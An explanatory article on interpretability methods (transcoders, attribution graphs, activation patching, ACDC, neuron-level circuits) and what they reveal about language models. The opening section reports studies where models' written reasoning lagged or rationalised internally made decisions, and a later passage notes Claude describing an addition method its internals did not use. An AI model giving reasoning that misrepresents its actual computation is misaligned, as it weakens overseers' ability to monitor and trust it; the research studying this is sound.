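# Circuit traces and formal specifications as explanations of language model behaviour

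## What are circuits, traces and formal specifications?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary is to come next. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine this computation. No programmer writes them, so there is no source code to consult when the model gives a surprising answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reconstruct something like that source code from the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the network computes while producing an output.

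Traces, circuits and formal specifications differ greatly in how much of a model's behaviour they cover. A trace is a record, usually a graph, of the internal steps that led to the model's output on one prompt. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. A formal specification states what a component must do for every input in a given domain, precisely enough for a machine to check. Researchers have obtained the strongest guarantees for small or specially built networks, not for the large models that people use every day.

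Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not replace internal traces because it need not match the internal computation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) decoded the final answer from the activations of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, far earlier than a monitor could identify it from the written text. The gap was widest on easy recall questions. On hard multi-step questions, the text looked more like genuine deliberation. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) decoded decisions to call a software tool, in some cases before the model had produced any reasoning. When they altered the activations to reverse the decision, the written reasoning often justified the reversal.

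### How a transformer produces a token

The models in question are transformers, and later circuit work has largely kept the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of them. Each token in the prompt first becomes a vector, its embedding. From there on the model keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream, and every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. With $x_t$ for the vector at position $t$, one layer does this:

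$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad x_t^{\text{next}} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

Real models also normalise the vector before each step. Layers only add to the stream, so its final value is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each part contributed.

The terms under the sum are attention heads, which move information between positions. A head has two separable parts. Its QK part (for query and key) determines which positions the head reads from. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to and including the current one, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Its OV part (for output and value) determines what the head copies from the positions that receive weight. If a model has to close a quotation, a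 head might use its QK part to find the opening mark and its OV part to copy whether that mark was single or double. The heads in a layer run independently of one another, and their outputs are added together.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, scales its own output vector by the result and adds that to the MLP's output. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the procedure starts again with that token appended to the text.

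### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Finding out what each neuron stands for mostly fails to explain a language model, because a typical neuron is active on several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress five synthetic input properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, but when each was rarely active, it stored more than two, along directions that were no longer at right angles. Properties stored this way interfere with each other. Five directions spread evenly around a circle lie 72 degrees apart, so one active property registers on each neighbour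 at cos 72°, about 0.31 of its strength, and as a negative value on the remaining two. A small negative offset followed by a cut-off at zero removes most of that interference, provided that few properties are active at once. The paper leaves open how far the finding applies to real networks.

If this picture is right, the natural unit of explanation is a direction in activation space rather than a neuron. Here, a feature means a direction or learned unit in a model's activations that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. This definition is deliberately loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* discusses three working definitions without firmly settling on one, and in practice researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common.

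A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network used to find such features. It expands an activation vector from the model into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Researchers train it to keep the rebuilding error low, with a penalty that keeps most features off. The result describes what the activations contain at one point in the model, but not how the next MLP transforms them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that connecting a feature before an MLP to a feature after it still requires going through a great many neurons, and that the strength of the connection changes with the input.

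A transcoder has nearly the same build and a different target: it imitates the MLP's output, given the MLP's input. In the version by Dunefsky and colleagues,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $z$ is the list of feature activations, and training minimises $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$. (Put $x$ in place of $\text{MLP}(x)$ and this becomes a loss for a sparse autoencoder.) Because the transcoder stands in for the whole nonlinear step, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position splits into two factors: how active the earlier feature is on this input, and a fixed number, the dot product of the vector that the earlier feature writes with the vector that the later one reads. The fixed number comes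 from the weights alone. A similar calculation on one feature in GPT-2 small, without any example text, ranked the fragments "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski" among the tokens that most strongly activate it, which suggests a feature for Polish surnames. The swap does not seem to cost readability. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small research model, the team found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and in 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. Transcoders can be large: those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. They are per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to the output of their own layer, whereas the features of a cross-layer transcoder may also write to later ones.

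### One task, three products

Suppose a small model reads a line of code with an unclosed string and has to close it with the matching quotation mark. After `print("hello` it should produce a double quotation mark, and after `print('hello` a single one.

A trace of the first prompt might show the token `("` activating two features, "opening quotation mark" and "double". An attention head carries "double" to the last position, where it raises the logit of the double mark. The trace describes only one run, so it doesn't show that the model handles the single mark in the same way, or even the double mark in a longer line. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace prompts through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say their graphs are valid only locally, and that the goal is to produce globally valid ones.

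A circuit for the task would be a claim that certain neurons and a certain attention head close strings in general. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero (in the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand is nonzero), then removed everything that a given task did not need. The resulting circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer contains one neuron that is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark and another that is positive on the double mark and negative on the single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark, and the second as its value, which it copies to the end of the string.

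The claim is limited to the task. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its parts and the rest of the network, and some of its nodes have less clear meanings on ordinary code than on the test prompts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Ameisen and colleagues note that "circuit" originally meant directions in activation space joined by weights, and that many papers now use it for almost any subgraph of components.

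A formal specification replaces "in general" with a domain and a tolerance:

$$\forall x \in D:\quad d\big(C(x),\, S(x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

A formal specification can state that, for all inputs $x$ in the domain $D$, the distance $d$ between the circuit's output $C(x)$ and the specified output $S(x)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. For the quotation task, let $D$ be every input that consists of one opening mark, single or double, and up to twenty further tokens, none of them a quotation mark. Let $C(x)$ be the probability that the circuit assigns to the double mark when the choice is between the two. Let $S(x)$ be 1 if the string opened with a double mark and 0 otherwise, and set $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The specification then requires the right mark to get a probability of at least 0.9 on every input in $D$, and a single input on which it gets less refutes the claim. With a vocabulary of a thousand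 other tokens, $D$ has more than $10^{60}$ members, so sampling cannot establish the claim. Checking it requires a verifier, a program that proves such a statement, finds a counterexample or fails to decide.

Here $S$ comes from a person's statement of the task, not from the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a related claim in which the full model replaces $S$. It requires that for every $z$ in a continuous region $Z$, the output of the circuit, with the rest of the network held at constant values, stay within $\delta$ of the full model's output. Neither claim implies the other, because a circuit can closely match a model that gets the task wrong, and it can meet $S$ while the model does something else. If both claims hold on the same inputs and under the same measure of distance, the model's output is within $\delta + \varepsilon$ of the specified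 output.

### Patching, ablation and two senses of faithfulness

The usual evidence for that link comes from experiments such as patching, which replaces an internal activation with another value to see what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of, say, one MLP layer, and inserts it at the same place in a run on the Colosseum prompt. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so the comparison doesn't pick out parts of the model that deal with language or sentence type.

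Ablation replaces an activation with a value that removes the original information, such as zero or the activation's average over a dataset. The average is somewhat more principled because zero has no special status inside a network.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Inserting activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while inserting activations from the corrupted run into the working one tests whether the behaviour needs that component. If an output needs both components A and B, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not repair it. If either component is enough, restoring one repairs the output, but damaging only one has no visible effect. An experimenter who patches one component at a time in only one direction can therefore miss real parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda state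 explicitly that patching results apply only to the prompts in the experiment.

Gao and colleagues found that a model could still perform the task when they froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, but that performance fell sharply when they ablated only the circuit's few nodes. They still do not consider average-value ablation a perfect measure of faithfulness.

Part of the difficulty is that "faithful" has two meanings. Behavioural faithfulness means that the circuit or replacement gives the same outputs as the model. Mechanistic faithfulness means that it reaches them by the same internal steps, so that it also predicts what happens when someone intervenes on those steps. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network that contains both of the following computations, where ⊕ yields 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

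- copy $x_2$
- compute $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$

Both return $x_2$ on all four possible inputs, so either would pass any check of its outputs, including a full proof. But flipping the intermediate value $x_1 \oplus x_2$ changes the result of the second line, and the first line has no such value. Ameisen and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own method, a stand-in that matches the model's activations and logits exactly on a prompt may still use different mechanisms.

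Knowing the actual mechanism helps predict what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Another circuit that Gao and colleagues extracted determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It uses an average rather than a count of open brackets. One head spreads its attention evenly over the preceding text, which gives the share of tokens that are open brackets, and a later head compares that share with a threshold. This gives the right answer on short lists. The team predicted two kinds of error from the mechanism, and both occurred. Stray open brackets in a code comment led the model to close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list diluted the average until the model closed it with only one. The same attack worked on ordinary dense models of similar ability. A specification that describes this circuit as a bracket counter would therefore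 be false as a general claim. It could hold at best for inputs where the list is limited in length and no stray brackets come before it.

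## How is an attribution graph built, and what does it show?

The list-closing circuit came from a model that Gao and colleagues had trained to be sparse. An ordinary language model has no such small circuit that can be read off directly. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the model's MLP layers with a transcoder and trace the computation in the resulting model. The attribution graph has a node for every prompt token, active feature and likely output on one prompt, plus nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge shows how much one node adds directly to another. The team developed the method on an 18-layer research model called 18L and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

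### The cross-layer transcoder

The team uses a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features that read there have the activations

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big).$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The transcoder then estimates the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ as

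$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The estimate for layer 10 thus adds up contributions from features in layers 1 to 10, and a feature that reads at layer 3 has a separate output vector for layer 3, for layer 4 and so on to the end. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

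$L_{\text{MSE}}$ is the squared error of the estimates, and $L_{\text{sparsity}}$ penalizes every active feature $i$. Because tanh flattens at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty comes close to counting active features. The factor $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the single vector formed by joining all the feature's output vectors. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening output vectors, without making anything sparser. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $c$ sets how soon it flattens.

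The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features, and the largest for Haiku has 30 million. Roughly a hundred to a few hundred of these are active on a typical token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 GPU.

In return, the CLT gives shorter paths from input to output. On the prompt `Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:`, the average path length in 18L is 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. One path in the per-layer graph consists entirely of Copenhagen features, which pass the same information along for seven steps. The CLT combines them into features at layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the model really does go through those steps, the graph no longer shows them.

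### An exact match on one prompt

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model, which runs on any text but is not accurate enough to study by itself. With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's top next token matches 18L's on only half of the test prompts, which exclude tokens that 18L predicts wrongly or with high confidence. An error at one layer also distorts the input to the next.

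So for each prompt the team builds a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and its normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides a vector to keep its scale steady. At each layer $\ell$ and position $c$ they then add a constant error vector to the transcoder's output,

$$e_c^{\ell} = y_c^{\ell} - \hat{y}_c^{\ell},$$

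and fix the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.

Every activation and logit in the local replacement model now equals the original model's by construction. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Each new prompt requires new error vectors and attention patterns.

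Freezing makes the arithmetic linear, because the only operations left between one feature and the next are addition to the residual stream, multiplication by the heads' OV matrices and scaling by constants. It also means that the graph shows what information a head moved from a position but not why the head attended there.

### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features (each at one position), error nodes and output nodes for the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

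$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of $s$ adds to the input of $t$.

To see where $w_{s \to t}$ comes from, start at the target. Before JumpReLU, feature $t$ has a pre-activation $h_t$, the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream at its layer and position. In the local replacement model that stream is a sum, and every term in it goes back to one source: a token embedding, an error vector, or a feature's output vector multiplied by its activation. Write $J_{\ell}$ for the matrix that carries the encoder vector of $t$ backwards, along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, to the place where $s$ writes at layer $\ell$. Routes through other features do not count, because those features are nodes with edges of their own. Then

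$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell}\, W_{\text{enc},t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}.$$

The sum runs over $\ell$ because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers before $t$ reads. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to the open model Gemma-3-4b-it with per-layer transcoders, so the sum has a single term. Edges from token and error nodes have the same form but no activation factor.

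The pre-activation equals the sum of the incoming edges exactly. Nothing goes missing, because the error nodes hold everything the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and nothing bends, because the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that comes after the sum. (Transcoders with bias terms add constants to the sum.)

Here is a graph with three nodes and invented numbers. Feature $p$ has activation 2. Its weight to feature $q$ is 1.5 and its weight to the output $o$ is 0.25. The weight from $q$ to $o$ is 0.5. The edge from $p$ to $q$ is 2 × 1.5 = 3, which is above $q$'s threshold of 1, so $q$ has activation 3. The output receives 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 from $p$ and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from $q$, which gives a logit of 2.

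If we now reduce $p$ from 2 to 0.6, scaling the whole graph in proportion gives a predicted logit of 0.6. But the pre-activation of $q$ drops to 0.9, below its threshold, so $q$ switches off and the logit is only 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The edges describe the original run, so we can't rely on them to predict the output once an intervention pushes a feature across its threshold.

One backward pass through the frozen model computes all the edges into a node. For an output node, the pass starts from the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector, so the edges measure support for that token relative to the whole vocabulary.

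### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Keeping only the largest would be a poor way to shrink it, since a feature may do most of its work through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure influence along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that these add up to one. In the resulting matrix $A$ (a matrix of shares, unlike the raw edge values $A_{s \to t}$ above), the entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the share of the input to $t$ that comes from $s$. The matrix $A^2$ then contains the influence along paths of two steps, $A^3$ along paths of three, and all paths together give

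$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

In the invented example, $q$ gets all of its input from $p$, while $o$ gets a quarter from $p$ and three quarters from $q$. With the nodes in the order $p, q, o$,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The direct edge contributes only 0.25 to the influence of $p$ on the output, but the path through $q$ contributes another 1 × 0.75, so the total influence of $p$ is 1. Taking absolute values removes the signs. If the edge from $p$ to $o$ had been −0.5, the logit would have been 1 instead of 2, but $B$ would be the same.

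To prune the graph, the algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output nodes, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together make up 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by its share times the influence of its target, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that make up 98% of their total. The team chose both thresholds by hand. These settings typically remove 90% of a graph's nodes and about 99.8% of its edges.

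Pruning a graph until it fits on a screen removes a good part of what the transcoder captured, and how much depends on the node threshold. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by each node's influence, that comes from features and tokens rather than from error nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors here. For one acronym prompt, a threshold of 0.95 leaves 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, the default of 0.8 leaves 55 nodes with 0.70, and 0.7 leaves 27 nodes with 0.58.

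Training the transcoder to keep fewer features active can also make the graph sparser. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared this approach with pruning on GPT-2. They recommend combining the two by training with five to ten times more active features than the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of the method because researchers can check a feature on every problem of a given size. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form `calc: a+b=` with numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid. A feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a particular last digit appears as regular stripes.

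The graph for `calc: 36+59=` shows several parallel paths. On the ones-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, written _6 + _9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. On a rough-magnitude path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path carries the magnitude at medium precision. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

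Features such as _6 + _9 act like entries in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason why some such step has to exist. A feature that receives separate inputs from the two numbers has a pre-activation of the form $f(a) + g(b)$, up to a constant. Suppose it is meant to detect "the sum is 5" and is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Since

$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)],$$

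it must also be active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, where the sum is not 5. No feature can therefore go from the two numbers to a general sum in one step.

The researchers group features that play the same role into supernodes by hand. To test the graph, they set each supernode's features in the original model to the negative of their normal activation. Suppressing _6 shut down the ones-digit path and left the magnitude path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. When they suppressed _9, it answered 91. The two answers don't fit a simple explanation in which the model adds the remaining digit to itself. That would explain 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but suppressing _9 should then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues report this mismatch and warn against reading much into the digits.

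The experiments support the separation between the paths more strongly. Suppressing the low-precision features for the two numbers weakened the magnitude path and left the ones digit alone. Reversing _6 + _9 spread the answers over a range of about 5. Some of this agreement is expected, however, because the experiments hold the attention patterns fixed and the MLP outputs at preset values in a chosen range of layers. Under those conditions, the weights nearly guarantee a feature's effect on the next one in line. The informative results are the knock-on effects, above all the changed answers.

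The same lookup feature is also active outside arithmetic prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model had to produce the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the _6 + _9 feature with the _9 + _9 feature, the model wrote 1998 instead. In `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 and also help activate the features that lead to 27. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph for its answer to the sum contained the same parallel paths as before.

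Some of this carries over to other sums, because part of each edge depends on a weight that is the same for every prompt. That part is the route that runs straight through the residual stream. For the features that are active on addition problems, these fixed weights show that "ends in 5" receives input from 7 + 8 as well as 6 + 9. Across all features, the weights are much harder to interpret, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them.

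Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also cite evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark for a rival account of addition, in which models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs show lookup tables instead. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not the shape in which the model stores it, so they may break a smooth structure into separate entries. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary. The interventions support the claim that the model handles magnitude and last digit separately, but they are weaker evidence that the model itself stores a table.

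### Making graphs of open models

The interface shows the graph with the prompt at the bottom and the output at the top. Clicking a feature brings up the texts on which it is most active, the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and its strongest connections. The user can follow a path from node to node, pin interesting nodes to a smaller diagram, and group and label them there.

Researchers outside Anthropic can make attribution graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library released by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). Given a model and trained transcoders, it computes the graph, displays it in the browser and lets users change feature values to see how the output responds. By default it includes at most 7,500 features, and up to ten output tokens or enough to cover 95% of the probability. A free cloud GPU with 15 GB of memory is enough for Gemma-2 2B. The website Neuronpedia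 runs the same tool without installation and supports interventions on Gemma-2 2B. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there when Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote their overview.

The documentation of version 0.5.0, which comes from a different GitHub account than the one in the project's citation, lists transcoders for these models:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
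|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2B) | yes | yes, in two sizes (426K and 2.5M) |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | yes | yes |
| Qwen-3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B) | yes | not listed |
| Gemma-3 (270M to 27B) | yes, with a slower experimental backend | not listed |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | not listed | yes |

For most of the larger models, then, users have to make do with per-layer transcoders. On GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did better even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Their replications on small open models gave graphs that generally made sense but had some unreadable parts and missing pieces. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", for instance, Gemma-2 2B activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and a shortcut also leads straight from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found the same combination in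 Haiku.

Anyone who wants a CLT for another model has to train it. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, provide an open library that trains CLTs and passes them to circuit-tracer. As an example, they trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, using 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Storing the model's activations for that run would take about 20 terabytes, or about 4 with compression. They report a completeness of about 0.95.

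### A study of planning across model sizes

Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used circuit-tracer to test whether language models plan words ahead without writing the plan down. Earlier studies had mostly shown that future words can be decoded from a model's activations. This paper uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to produce a context in which the word fits (backward planning).

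The simplest test is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". The dataset has 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, and 105 of them require "an". The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion did better, but only the one with 14 billion got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

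The graphs suggested a reason, since features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is" and fed features that promote "an". These planning features carried more of the total influence when a model chose "an" correctly than when it failed, though never a large share. To test the link, the experiment used a fixed rule to select planning features: each had to be active on the last word of the prompt, and either promote the planned word or be most active on texts that contain it. Setting these features to zero made models lose "an" answers they had got right. Multiplying them by five corrected many of the answers they had got wrong, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on the "a" cases, and boosting random features did not help.

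The "accountant" feature seems to promote the token "an" mostly through other features, because freezing those features so that only direct effects could get through removed most of the effect. The model may still be treating "an accountant" as one long word rather than planning ahead. That explanation is less plausible for a second task, in which models had to write "there is 1" rather than "there are 1" after a subtraction, and the planning features appeared there too. Results were weaker on a third task, with Spanish articles.

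Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found features for "rabbit" in Haiku that were active before the model began the line ending in that word, and that also shaped the words leading up to it. They saw such planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Its graphs mostly show a simpler mechanism, in which features for the sound that ends the first line stay at that position until attention retrieves them near the end of the second line.

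One test of whether this counts as planning was to suppress those sound features and insert the ones for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the features do steer the ending. A second test removed the last word from each altered second line and from the original one, then let the model finish both while it was still being steered towards the new rhyme. If the altered line had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from the altered line, but it did equally well from either. The result fits forward planning without backward planning. However, the rule for finding sound features missed a fair number of them, and a few graphs of the 14-billion-parameter model did contain features that set up short phrases such as "in the night".

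## What other kinds of trace do circuit tools produce?

An attribution graph gets its nodes from a transcoder and covers one prompt. Other circuit tools use different nodes, such as whole attention heads, single neurons or pieces of the weight matrices. Some of their results cover a whole task or even every prompt, but usually the result is harder to read or the model is less capable.

### Graphs of heads and MLP layers

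The coarsest graphs have one node per attention head and one per MLP layer. An edge represents what one node's output contributes to a later node's input. Because all components share the residual stream, almost any node can feed any later one. GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of possible edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

The classic example is a circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand in GPT-2 small, for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Early heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Other heads carry this information to the last position, where it makes heads called name movers attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

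Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this kind of search with an algorithm called ACDC. The user supplies a set of prompts and a corrupted version of each, for instance with different names. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

1. Take an edge that leads into the current node and replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values too.
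2. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the original model's, usually with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same.
3. If removing the edge $e$ from the current graph $H$ makes this distance grow by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave it out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. When all edges into a node are done, move to the next node towards the input.

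The test in step 3, with $M$ for the full model, is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

The remaining graph describes a task rather than one prompt. It shows which heads matter but not what they carry, so a person still has to find out that a given head moves names. The graph can also depend on the order of the tests. If two heads do the same job, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and keep the other because the task then depends on it. An overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), credits ACDC with recovering the complete indirect-object circuit, but Conmy and colleagues claim only that it recovers most of a circuit of this kind.

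ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient estimate. If $z_u$ is the output of node $u$, $x_v$ the input of node $v$ and $m$ the measure of the behaviour, the score of the edge is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \big(z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}.$$

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every edge from one run on each version of the prompt and one backward pass. The estimates are rough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that they explain only about 27% of the variance in the true patching effects on one task, completing Python documentation. The method still recovers known circuits better than ACDC does, because it only has to rank the edges correctly.

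A gradient estimate fails badly where the model's response has levelled off. Suppose the measure depends on a head's output $z$ as $\min(z, 1)$, with $z = 3$ on the original prompt and $z = 0$ on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the measure from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $z = 3$ is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients correct this error by averaging the gradient between the two values. Here the average is 1/3, which gives the correct effect of 1/3 × (0 − 3) = −1.

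*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* names the version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, as generally the strongest automated method on MIB, a public benchmark for finding circuits. It also describes edge pruning, which learns a mask over all edges by gradient descent, and ACC++ (2026), which follows information through the heads' QK matrices in a single run without patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) lists several other corrections for particular weak points of the gradient, such as its path through the softmax. It also warns that, for the whole family of methods, accurate scores for single components do not guarantee that the selected components reproduce the behaviour together.

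### Graphs of single neurons

A graph that treats an MLP layer as one node doesn't explain much, because the layer does too many things. Neurons are the obvious smaller unit, but circuit researchers have mostly avoided them because they respond to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University and the research lab Transluce argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes many neurons. When the team used the neurons' own activations instead, circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, became about a hundred times smaller.

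A better attribution method called RelP closed most of the remaining gap to sparse autoencoder features. RelP freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators, much as an attribution graph does. But the original MLP stays in place, and RelP freezes only the factor by which each neuron's activation function scales its input. The score of a neuron $v$ on one prompt is its activation times the gradient through this linearised model:

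$$\text{RelP}_v = v(x)\, \frac{\partial m_{\text{linearised}}}{\partial v(x)}.$$

Wherever the model multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient. With $2 \times 3 = 6$, activation times gradient would credit each factor with 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient gives each factor 3, so the credits add up to the output. RelP needs one backward pass, while the team's integrated gradients needed ten, and it was the best attribution method in the team's own test on MIB.

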